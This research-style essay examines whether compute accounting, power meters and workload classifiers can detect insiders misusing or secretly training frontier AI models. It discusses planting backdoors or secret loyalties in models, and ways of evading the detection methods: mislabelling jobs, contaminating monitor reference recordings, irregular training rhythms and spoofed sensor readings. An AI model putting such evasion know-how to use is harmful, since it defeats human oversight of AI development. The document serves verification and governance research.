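# Why inference-based misuse of existing frontier models escapes compute-based detection

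## Insiders with access to unreleased models, and what compute records could show

Compute accounting is a proposed check on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). An auditor, a regulator or the company's own board adds up the computing work done by the company's chips over some period, subtracts the work that declared projects explain, and asks about whatever is left. It is meant to catch undeclared activity, above all by insiders, who are people with authorised access to a developer's models or systems, from junior engineers up to the chief executive. An insider might secretly build a new model or put improper questions to an existing one, and these activities leave different kinds of traces.

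### Training, inference and tokens

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets or changes those weights. The developer feeds the model huge quantities of text, compares its predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to make the next predictions slightly better. A later stage, post-training, uses examples and graded exercises to shape how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. For a leading model, both stages together use thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers can also train a finished model a little further on a small set of examples, which they call fine-tuning.

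Inference is running a finished model, with its weights fixed, to produce output. The model processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. It generates its answer one token at a time, with a new round of arithmetic for each, so the compute used rises with the number of tokens. One conversation uses almost no compute compared with a training run, but the total is large for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

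Training a model and running it both use compute, the computing work that AI chips do. Engineers measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication) or chip-hours. The same chips can usually do either job, so a cluster that trains a model one month can serve customers the next.

### Models in use before outsiders know of them

A company's staff have usually been working with a model for some time before its public release. Researchers call this internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. The report gives two reasons to expect more of it. First, AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable staff, so a model that can do part of their job is worth a lot in-house, and each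 gain speeds up work on the next model. Second, secrecy has commercial value. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues think it likely that a growing number of systems will stay inside the company, possibly for as long as they are in use.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, is a documented case. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff got access to an early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour internal review meant to make sure that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. Anthropic published the card on April 7, six weeks later. Even then it held the model back from general release, largely because of its skill at attacking software, and offered it to a small number of partners for defensive work. Outsiders did learn of the model's existence a little earlier, since a developer's blog post, *Claude Mythos* (2026), puts an accidental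 leak nine days before the announcement. That still leaves about a month. Nor was the internal use a small trial: Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a model in wide use across research, training and security. (Mythos Preview is an example of timing here, not of misuse.)

Outsiders can't easily tell whether six weeks is typical. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) puts the usual lead at weeks or months and adds that it has probably been shorter for more recent models, though the exact length is often unknown.

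Insiders may also have a different version of the model from the one the public gets. During development, companies keep versions that have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, partly because testers can't learn from a refusal whether a model could help someone make a weapon. According to Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, the company used such a "helpful only" version in some of its risk evaluations.

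Outsiders see little of how developers use their models internally. California and the European Union have begun to require some reporting on internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds no standard procedure for such reporting, and lists misuse by company insiders as a concern. Anthropic's risk update is unusually detailed about how the company uses Mythos Preview, but its threat model covers harm the model might cause on its own and expressly excludes intentional misuse by people.

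### The threat from insiders

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe what such misuse could lead to. The paper, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse or tell a journalist. If AI systems can do that work, the would-be ruler needs far fewer people, which weakens a check that has long protected societies.

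Part of their concern is exclusive access. They list capabilities that would help someone take power: strategic planning, persuasion, cyber offence (breaking into computer systems) and weapons development. They expect access to these capabilities to narrow, whereas universal access could let rival groups keep one another in check. Rising costs would leave fewer companies at the frontier, and tighter security rules would limit the most dangerous capabilities to fewer staff within each company. Those rules may not bind the people at the top. A chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access by arguing that monitoring slows the work down or creates legal liability, and employees would find that hard to resist. In the extreme case, one person would direct millions of AI systems, all more capable than human experts.

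Another part is secret loyalties. Like a human spy, a secretly loyal AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it but serves somebody else. The authors think a leader of an AI company is the most likely culprit. Once the company's AI systems do most of its research, that person could order them to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. Years later, armed forces might buy systems descended from the tampered generation.

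The report also covers AI that is openly loyal to a single leader, such as military robots built to obey a head of state. Little about such systems needs to be hidden, so an account of hidden computing helps less against them.

### Which misuse needs new training

These dangers require very different work from an insider. A secret loyalty is a property of the weights, so someone has to train it in. Advice, persuasive text and descriptions of flaws in other people's software are outputs, so an insider can produce them through inference.

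| What the insider wants | What it takes | New training? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic, legal or political advice | An existing model that will not refuse | No |
| Persuasive messages | An existing model that will not refuse | No |
| Help with cyber offence | An existing model with strong cyber skills | No |
| Weapons designs | An existing model with strong research skills, then factories | Not for the design |
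| A model without guardrails, where none exists yet | Fine-tuning | Yes, a little |
| A secret loyalty in a later model | Tampering with that model's training | Yes, possibly within a declared run |
| A more capable model that nobody else knows of | A large training run | Yes, a lot |

The kinds of misuse in the lower rows of the table require training, but not always much extra compute. Secret loyalties are one example. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic used only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A developer's training data contains vastly more documents than that, and an insider who added a few hundred malicious ones would be using a run that the company had already declared. The experiment concerned simple backdoors,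 and a model that schemes on someone's behalf across many situations would presumably take much more effort to make. Still, the clearest case of misuse that requires a large hidden run is the last one in the table, where an insider secretly builds a whole new model.

Guardrails matter for the upper rows. If a company's only models refuse to help, an insider has to remove the refusals first, which fine-tuning can do. Forethought point out that technical staff routinely fine-tune models in ordinary research. If a version without guardrails already exists, the insider doesn't need to fine-tune one.

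Every "No" in the table also depends on the existing model being good enough at the task. If it is not, the insider must wait for a better model or train one.

### How far existing models are from this

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) says that all of its risk factors depend on capabilities "much more advanced than they are today", in systems that surpass top human experts. It says that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would have been very difficult at the time, and that it was unclear how large an advantage AI would ever have over people in politics and persuasion. The paper addresses these risks early because safeguards take time to build and should be in place before the capabilities arrive.

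In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Davidson said he did not think current training methods were bringing out strategic planning. Developers can test code automatically and train on the results, whereas a political plan plays out once, over months, among thousands of people with plans of their own. He therefore expected skill at strategy to come somewhat later than skill at coding and mathematics. But AI had turned out to be more persuasive than he expected. He recalled an experiment on a Reddit debating forum in which AI-written comments scored near the top of the human range, although he was speaking from memory, and the host believed the researchers would not publish the study.

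He was also unsure how much a person could do with exclusive access alone. Asked whether a head of state could use it to stage a coup without loyal AI systems already in place throughout government and the army, he called it "a lot less clear". He thought the obvious use of a private AI adviser would be to ask how to get such systems installed. Company leaders, by contrast, have exclusive access by default, but they would have to keep any AI system's loyalty to them secret, and somebody might test the stored weights with better methods five years later. They would also need influence over many specialised military systems that other people design and check.

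These doubts apply more to the coup itself than to an insider's private use of a model. If Davidson is right, that use is most likely to come early in a longer plan, as advice and preparation. This would be a good time to detect it, because others could still stop the plan. Some misuse also falls well short of a coup, such as a covert persuasion campaign in one election, which does not require AI that outclasses every human strategist.

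Models have changed unevenly since April 2025. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can autonomously find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Cyber offence is one of the capabilities on the Forethought list, so at least that part of the "much more advanced than today" statement is out of date. Other parts remain more accurate. Anthropic describes the same model as highly capable, but not fully reliable, at tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, which is still short of replacing a general staff. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models still lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on somebody's behalf, though they say this may change soon. Strategic planning is the hardest capability to assess, because running an exploit shows whether it works, but no comparable test exists for a plan to gain power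 over a country.

### Why compute looks like good evidence

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends, among other remedies, transparency about "who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute". It proposes sharing this information with trusted outsiders, and redacted versions with the public, so that more people can notice something illegitimate. It also calls for logging and reviewing what people do with the models.

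Of all these things, compute is the most tempting to rely on. Chips are physical objects that can't be copied like files, and they sit in buildings that draw a lot of electricity. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and spending on that scale attracts attention inside any company. Developers also already track compute for reasons unrelated to coups. The finance department pays for it, research teams compete for it, and scheduling software records which job ran on which machines.

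Reporting total chip-hours also reveals much less about a company than other audits do, so it is easier for the company to agree to. To search a model for a secret loyalty, an auditor needs deep access to the weights and training data, and may still miss it. An auditor who reads what staff ask the models will see many trade secrets.

Forethought recommends stricter safeguards for AI research that uses large amounts of compute, such as sign-off by more people and deeper review, because big projects carry a greater risk of producing undetectable loyalties or powerful models without guardrails. That reasoning is about making models and does not automatically apply to using them. A legislator might ask a model to list the weak points in a country's constitution in order to repair them, and an executive might request the same list in order to exploit them, but the chips would perform the same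 arithmetic for both. Forethought acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that some coup-related misuse shades into legal activity such as lobbying, and that finding a software flaw is the first step in fixing it.

Compute accounting measures how much compute was used, but whether a piece of inference is misuse depends on the user's purpose. Can the amount of compute reveal that purpose?

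## How a compute account is drawn up and how much it leaves unexplained

Before the amount of compute can be evidence of anything, an auditor has to find out what it is and how far off the figure might be. Counting the chips and listing the declared workloads is only the start, because the auditor must also estimate how much computing the chips performed and how much each workload should have taken. The account is then a subtraction:

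unexplained remainder = total performed − sum of declared workloads

Everything on the right-hand side is an estimate. With T for the total, D₁ to Dₙ for the declared workloads, e for the error on each figure and R for the remainder, the account looks like this:

R = (T ± e₀) − [(D₁ ± e₁) + (D₂ ± e₂) + … + (Dₙ ± eₙ)]

The remainder, R, contains any undeclared work plus all the errors in the other figures, and the auditor can't separate the two by subtraction. The errors don't cancel in the subtraction either. The error on R is the square root of the sum of their squares if they are independent, or their sum if they all push R in the same direction.

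### From measuring a customer to auditing a developer

The term "compute accounting" originally covered only half of this. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used it for estimating how much compute a customer consumed on a particular cluster. They wanted cloud companies, which rent out chips, to help governments enforce rules on large AI models, such as a US requirement at the time to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Knowing a customer's total helps with this even if nobody knows what the customer was doing, because no single workload can be larger than the total.

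In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) trace the term to papers from 2020 and 2022. In their expanded version, an auditor compares the sources of compute with its uses and checks that declared work accounts for a high fraction of the total, ideally all of it. They propose this for a treaty between rival states that inspect each other. Partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities, they consider only large-scale use, which they define as thousands of AI chips used for several months.

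*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that the operator of a data centre has to show that too little unverified chip time is left over for a violation, which in that paper means a large training run. Whether the remainder is small enough therefore depends on how much compute the forbidden activity needs. An account that leaves 1% of chip time unexplained can rule out an activity that needs 10%, but not one that needs 0.01%.

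### Estimating the total

Chips differ in speed, so it is convenient to count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at peak.

Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate how much compute a set of chips has performed. The theoretical estimate multiplies the chips' peak speed by the time they were available and by an assumed utilisation, the share of peak speed they reach in practice. For example, a thousand H100-equivalents running for 30 days at 40% of peak perform about 10^24 FLOP. The empirical estimate uses readings from the hardware, such as operations recorded by counters inside the chips, the flow of data to and from memory, or power consumption. These readings can be very precise, but they give only an upper limit for any one workload, since some of the operations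 may belong to another.

The assumed utilisation is the weak point of the theoretical estimate. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and how well engineers have tuned the software. The work done by the same chips in a month could therefore vary almost a hundredfold.

Even the count of chips needs checking, because a compute account covers only the chips on the inventory. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a recent US indictment of three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme that presented inspectors with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment runs and examine serial-number stickers for tampering. An insider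 at an AI company has less reason to stage such a deception, but somebody still has to confirm that the inventory is right.

### Listing the declared workloads

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing a company's compute into seven categories, which could serve as the account's headings: pre-training (the long first stage of training), mid-training, post-training, evaluation (testing models), experimentation, internal inference such as coding and research agents, and external deployment to customers. The paper uses these categories for a different purpose, to help track the automation of AI research. If internal inference takes a growing share of a company's compute, AI systems may be doing more of its research.

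Chan and colleagues think that leading companies probably track their total compute carefully, since pre-training alone takes months of planning and reserved hardware. Sorting that compute by use is harder, and companies still need to develop systems to do it. The paper suggests software that tags each job sent to a cluster and the logs of internal chats and agents. Companies might also define the categories differently. The breakdown is commercially sensitive too, because it would show competitors how much hardware a company has and how productively it does research. In 2024, many frontier companies stopped publishing even their pre-training compute. An auditor would presumably have to see the figures in confidence.

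### Why honest figures don't match

Even if the company has declared everything, the two sides of the account will still differ. A technique called recomputation is one example of why.

Each training step has a forward pass (the prediction) and a backward pass (working out the adjustments to the weights). The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing all of them would take a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. The chips then do some of the arithmetic twice, although the training method requires it only once.

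Engineers distinguish model FLOP, which count each required operation once, from hardware FLOP, which count everything the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which the declared workload is 10^25 FLOP and the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. If the difference came from repeating operations, known as recomputation, an auditor who counted only what the training method requires would find 5 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained even though the company had done nothing wrong. But accepting recomputation as an explanation without checking would leave compute equal to half the declared run unverified.

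Inference normally involves no recomputation, as Baker and colleagues point out, so model FLOP and hardware FLOP are the same. This removes one source of error from the inference entries, but utilisation remains another. Crashed runs and chips shared by several teams also cause discrepancies.

An appendix by Baker and colleagues compares three ways of estimating the two sides.

| Approach | Total compute | Compute explained by declared work | Main difficulty |
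|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient execution | Chip-hours in which the chips were active | Declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × best achievable utilisation) | Honest inefficiency looks like missing compute |
| Estimate operations from measurements | Hardware FLOP inferred from power and other readings | Declared model FLOP × an allowed ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP | The energy cost of an operation varies |
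| Match physical patterns | Chip-hours in which the chips were active | Chip-hours whose power use or data traffic fits a verified workload | Different work might produce a similar pattern |

With the method of assumed efficiency, the auditor deliberately assumes that the company's engineering is very good. Otherwise, a company that ran its declared work faster than expected would have spare chip time that did not appear in the account. This caution can make an honest company look as if it is hiding chip use. If the servers answering customers' requests reach 10% of peak speed and the auditor assumes 12%, the declared work accounts for only five-sixths of the chip-hours, and the other sixth seems to be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest that auditors assume a realistic optimum and give the company technical help to reach it. For training, about 50% of peak is already common, so the auditor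 at least has a benchmark.

An invented account shows how much such errors matter at scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put OpenAI's capacity at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In this example, a reference developer of that size has 1,224 million H100-equivalent chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Jobs occupy the chips for 1,150 million of these hours, and the auditor knows this total to within 1% and each declared entry to within 3%.

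| Entry | Million chip-hours | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Total in use | 1,150 | ±11.5 |
| Pre-training | 200 | ±6 |
| Mid-training and post-training | 120 | ±3.6 |
| Evaluation | 30 | ±0.9 |
| Experimentation | 300 | ±9 |
| Internal inference | 100 | ±3 |
| External deployment | 388 | ±11.6 |
| Unexplained remainder | 12 | ±20 if the errors are independent, ±46 if they all lean the same way |

The remainder is about 1% of the company's capacity, or what 17,000 H100-equivalents supply in a month. But its margin of error is larger than the remainder. Even if the errors in the entries are independent, the true figure could easily be zero or more than 30 million chip-hours. So although every entry is accurate to within 3%, the auditor can't tell whether 17,000 chips were used all month for something undeclared.

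### Company records and outside sensors

How small the errors can get depends mostly on what the auditor is willing to trust.

A company's board, or an auditor it has invited in, can start from the records of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe how cloud companies can use such records to calculate each job's compute by multiplying peak speed, utilisation, active seconds and the number of chips, then check the job totals against the chip-hours billed. Counting in chip-hours throughout avoids most of the trouble with utilisation, because the scheduler books an hour to a job no matter how efficiently the job used it. The remainder is then the hours that belong to no job, which should be few in a well-run company.

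The drawback is that the auditor relies on the company's description of each job, and the entry for an inference server doesn't show what people asked the model.

The account's reliability also depends on who controls the records. Heim and colleagues consider billing data highly difficult or impossible for a cloud customer to alter. That is because the cloud company keeps it. A developer that owns its data centres keeps its own records, and although Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply there, nobody outside the firm holds a second copy. A junior researcher probably couldn't change the scheduler's records, but a chief executive could perhaps find someone willing to do it.

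An inspector from a rival state would not accept such records, so Baker and colleagues propose sensors that are physically separate from the chips, such as electricity meters on the equipment that powers each server, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Counting active chip-hours this way looks feasible, since a working machine draws considerably more power than an idle one. Counting operations is much harder, because the energy an operation uses depends on the kind of arithmetic, the traffic to memory, the clock speed and the cooling. The weather also has a small effect. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day when it trained its Llama 3 model.

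The inspector would also want to re-run samples of the declared work, on a separate cluster that both sides trust, to check that the company described it accurately. Little of this equipment exists in a tested form. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined party could get around the hardware-based methods until there has been substantial research on them.

An insider at an AI company falls between these cases. The board may be entitled to see every record, far more than a foreign inspector would get, but the insider may manage the people who keep those records, so it is useful to know how much the auditor could establish without relying on their records.

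### What a power meter can establish

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the most hidden computation that an inspector could not rule out from a power meter reading, as a fraction of the most the machine could have done in that period. A result of 0.1 would mean that the inspector can rule out hidden work above a tenth of the machine's capacity, but cannot tell whether a smaller amount took place.

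The analysis assumes a well-equipped inspector. The meter is perfect and tamper-proof, and someone has separately confirmed that the declared work ran. The inspector also knows the work's number format, meaning how many bits the chip used for each number, which has a large effect on energy use.

The difficulty is that a given amount of energy doesn't correspond to a single number of operations. On an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, Kimpson and colleagues found that operations in a common 16-bit format cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). The difference came mostly from the data that the chip was multiplying. The power the card drew while doing no declared work varied too, over a range of 41 watts once they had allowed for error in the meter. An inspector who doesn't know where in these ranges the machine was has to leave room for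 the whole spread:

hidden work ≤ (spread in energy per declared operation × declared operations + spread in background energy) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

Any hidden work also has to fit into the machine time the declared work leaves free. The smaller of these two limits applies, and Kimpson and colleagues report that its maximum across levels of declared activity is 1.16.

A fraction above 1 arises because capacity is measured in the declared 16-bit format, while the chip can perform simpler 8-bit operations up to twice as fast. The meter could therefore miss more work than the whole machine could have done in the declared format.

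The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound, and it may be too pessimistic because it assumes that every unknown quantity takes its worst value at the same time, which perhaps no real workload could achieve. So Kimpson and colleagues also compared pairs of real runs that used the same total energy, one of them containing extra work. The extra work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true limit for this kind of inspection lies between 0.41 and 1.16. An inspector who can't rule out hidden work using 41% of the machine's capacity can't detect hidden work using 1%, so where the limit falls in that range makes no practical difference.

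The bound falls as the inspector learns more, or is willing to assume more.

| What the inspector knows or assumes, each row adding to those above | Largest hidden work, as a fraction of capacity |
|---|---|
| A trusted meter and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The actual energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it under known conditions | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work costs at least as much energy as two measured samples of language-model computation | 0.071 |
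| The chip was in use throughout, so its background power can't have been that of a cold card | 0.059 |

The bound drops to 0.34 only if the inspector knows the clock speed at which the declared work originally ran, because a chip's energy per operation changes with its clock speed. The company could report the speed, but then the inspector is trusting the company again. Kimpson and colleagues say that no independent method of measuring it is ready for use, although an antenna beside the rack might one day pick up the clock's signal. Without such a method, re-running the work achieves very little and the bound stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues also assume a small difference between the inspector's hardware and the company's. A larger difference, which they think plausible between different manufacturers' chips, gives a bound of 0.54.

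The next drop, to 0.071, comes from a more realistic assumption about the hidden work. In Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, the operations that used the least energy multiplied zeros, which accomplishes nothing. When they ran part of a real language model on real text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much, so the same unexplained energy would cover only about a fifth of the work. The higher figure seems a fair assumption for most things an insider would want from a model. But it comes from two configurations of one layer from one fairly small model, and Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful computation uses this much energy.

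Kimpson and colleagues separately consider one further assumption, which helps more against hidden training than against hidden inference. If the inspector may assume that any hidden work used the 16-bit format, the bound of 1.16 falls to 0.66. They find this assumption reasonable for someone secretly training a frontier model, because 8-bit pre-training would not produce the capabilities such a person wants. It is much less reasonable for someone running a finished model. Baker and colleagues note that converting a model's weights to a simpler number format is common because it makes the model cheaper to run.

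All these numbers come from tests on A100s in one cluster, with energy readings taken from a sensor inside the chip. A real inspector would use a meter on the power supply, which would also pick up cooling and conversion losses and so make the bound worse. But Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a trusted sensor that measured background power directly could reduce the 0.059 figure to 0.030.

### Three remainders for a large developer

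For the reference developer, with its 1.7 million H100-equivalents, three sizes of remainder cover a wide range of possible accounts.

| Remainder | H100-equivalents | Chip-hours in 30 days | FLOP in 30 days at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,700 | 1.2 million | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 1% | 17,000 | 12 million | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 5.9% | about 100,000 | 72 million | 2.6 × 10^26 |

The 0.1% and 1% figures are illustrative, and neither comes from reconciling a real company's books. A remainder of 0.1% would require excellent records and an auditor who trusts them. Physical measurement seems unlikely to be that precise, since the time of day alone changed Meta's throughput by at least 1%. The 1% figure is a guess at how much good records with ordinary gaps might leave unexplained. Chan and colleagues remark that companies track compute meticulously, which is some reason to expect a low figure,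 but they don't say how low.

The 5.9% is based on measurements, but using it here goes beyond what they covered. Kimpson and colleagues derived it for a single chip and say it is an open question whether it extends to a whole facility, because a company can spread its work over many chips in many ways. The figure also refers to operations at peak speed, while the table treats it as a share of chip time. That is the more cautious reading, since chips doing real work run well below their peak and would need more time to perform the same number of operations. The figure also depends on the assumption about clock speed, which no inspector can currently check. With today's instruments, an auditor who relied on power readings alone would leave far more than 5.9% unexplained.

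A fixed percentage also means more chips as a company grows. If the reference developer doubled its fleet and the auditor still accounted for its capacity to within 1%, the unexplained capacity would rise from 17,000 H100-equivalents to 34,000, but an insider would still need the same amount for a given task with a given model.

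## Why a hidden large training run shows up in the account

Suppose an insider secretly trains a new frontier model. The run needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as the largest run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025, and lasts 90 days with the chips at 40% of peak speed. Each H100-equivalent then performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 over the 90 days:

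chips needed = (5 × 10^26) ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 160,000

The reference developer has 1.7 million chips, so the run would occupy 9.5% of them for three months. In the invented monthly account, the chips were idle for 74 million chip-hours, but the run would need 116 million that month. The other 42 million would have to come from declared projects, and the teams waiting for those chips would probably ask where they had gone. The unexplained remainder would rise from 12 million chip-hours to 128 million, well above the worst-case error of 46 million.

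An insider could use fewer chips for longer. The table shows how long the same run would take within each of the three remainders.

| Unexplained share of capacity | H100-equivalents | Time needed for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,700 | 23 years |
| 1% | 17,000 | 2.3 years |
| 5.9% | about 100,000 | 4.8 months |

If a training run takes too long, a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, applies an earlier formula in which the longest sensible run is one divided by the combined yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At recent rates, that is about 4.5 months. A 2.3-year run is therefore hopeless for anyone who wants a frontier model, but a 4.8-month run is not. An auditor with only the 5.9% account, which rests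 on the power-reading bound from Kimpson and colleagues, could miss a patient insider.

The margin also shrinks for smaller models. Rahman quotes Epoch AI's estimates of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which on the same assumptions come to 1.2% and 0.4% of the reference developer's chips. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to roughly a third each year, so a run that matches last year's best models keeps getting easier to hide. But an insider has little reason to train such a model in secret when the company already has a better one to copy or fine-tune. The account works best against someone who wants to surpass the company's own models, because that takes a very large run.

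### Long reservations and fast links

Subtraction alone doesn't reveal the run if the insider mislabels it. In the invented account, experimentation took 300 million chip-hours a month, and somebody with enough authority might record another 116 million under that category. The auditor would then need evidence of what the chips were doing.

Large training jobs differ from most other work because the chips must keep combining their results so that all of them use the same weights. Each chip processes different batches of text or holds a different part of the model. The data exchanged after each batch can be about as large as the whole model. Developers therefore reserve thousands of chips together for weeks, with special high-speed connections between the servers.

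*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) turns these features into a test that cloud companies could run mostly on records they already keep. The test compares a job's total operations, operations per second and data rate between servers with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, while one above only some counts as "potentially training" and an inspector examines it more closely. Because someone could split a large run into pieces, a second procedure adds up jobs that ran one after another, or side by side while exchanging data. For the same reason, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 operations for a single job when the legal limit is 10^26.

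They argue that a developer can disguise a training job only by adding activity, such as fake internet traffic, because the job still needs its compute and its connections. They base this on stated assumptions and had no representative records of frontier training to test it on. The rule would also be less selective inside an AI company than at a cloud provider. Customer inference in the invented account uses about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP a month, so the total alone would mark it as potential training, and most of the useful evidence would have to come from the connections between servers.

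### Weight updates in the current of a single chip

A training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an update, in which the chip writes the adjusted weights to memory. Inference has only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of training, inference and non-AI work, using seventeen language models. Their classifier distinguished the three kinds of work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The update was the clearest sign of training, because it mainly moves data in and out of memory, which makes the chip's power draw dip briefly.

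Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways, which reduced its speed by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises. The fourth was low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a model by adjusting a small set of added weights, and the classifier caught 48% to 88% of those recordings, depending on the model. Adding a rule that searched for the dip raised this to at least 98%.

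An auditor could use sensors inside the chip instead of installing probes. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari tested classifiers on sensor readings from 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, and from inference and non-AI work. Gargiulo and Kulp report that accuracy against disguises averaged 98.2% but fell to 42.6% for the hardest. The company's own software reads those sensors, so an insider who controls it could substitute false readings.

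Classifiers like these need examples of training workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used an H200 to test a monitor that needs recordings of only the declared work and raises an alarm whenever the GPU's supply current looks different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

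The monitor's weak point is its reference recording, which someone has to make on the company's own chip. When Kimpson let a little training into the recording, the monitor began to miss hidden training but raised no alarm on declared work. A senior insider might be able to contaminate the recording in the same way unless independent staff supervise it. The experiment was also limited to one small model, with 168 million parameters, and three kinds of declared activity. Researchers at a frontier developer run new experiments every day, and a monitor with no recording of them could flag each one as undeclared.

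### A rhythm in the building's power draw

A meter on a whole building's power supply is much easier to install than probes on more than a million chips, and large training runs produce a signal there too. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. Since they all do this together, the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose a way to find this rhythm even when it drifts, as it does in real runs when a chip overheats or a network link slows down. Their method has three steps:

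1. Divide the meter's readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculate how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
2. Compare each frequency with the typical level in the same frame, so that a rhythm stands out as a peak.
3. Find the path from frame to frame that follows the strongest peaks while changing frequency as little as possible.

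The path's score is

score = (sum of peak heights − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

Peak height is measured on a logarithmic scale, and each sixteenth of a cycle per second that the path moves lowers its score by one unit. A training run scores highly because its peak moves slowly enough for the path to follow. Inference fluctuates at many frequencies at once because requests arrive and finish at different times, so no single path stays on a peak for long.

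Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real training facility, so they simulated one. They took the training pattern from a published model of data-centre power and wrote their own model of inference. In each simulation, one dominant job had 90% of the building's peak AI power, and small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The task was to tell from five minutes of readings whether the dominant job was training or inference.

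With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected every run when the rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of runs when it drifted very strongly. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The meter only needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaging power use over no more than half a second.

Kimpson and colleagues then had the simulated developer try to hide the training run, using eight strategies at 46 settings. Detection stayed at 95% or above in 43 of those settings. The main exception was making the rhythm extremely irregular, and the most effective version of this hid 73% of five-minute windows. But combining the windows from a full day exposed 87% of runs that used this version, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

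Irregular training is also inefficient. In tests with a language model of 30 million parameters, the version that best evaded detection needed 93% more compute to learn as much. If that held at the frontier, which nobody has tested, hiding the insider's run from the meter would increase it from 160,000 chips to about 310,000, or 18% of the company's fleet, and nearly double the gap in the compute account.

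The simulated results depend on how closely the model matches real inference, which Kimpson and colleagues have not checked against measurements. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm, and some data centres may install them anyway to protect the electricity grid. Other repetitive work, including some kinds of batch inference, could cause false alarms.

An AI company poses a further problem because it has plenty of legitimate training to declare. The method can detect a training-like rhythm in a building, but not whose run is producing it or how big that run is. It would be most informative in a building that is supposed to serve only customers. In a building that already houses a declared run, an auditor would have to match each rhythm to a job in the scheduler's records. The hidden run would also have to account for enough of the metered power. Kimpson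 and colleagues still detected the main job every time when they cut its share of the power to 20%, but a company-wide meter in this example would show a share nearer 10%, which is below the range they tested. The auditor should therefore meter each building separately, since 160,000 tightly linked chips would make up a large part of any building that housed them.

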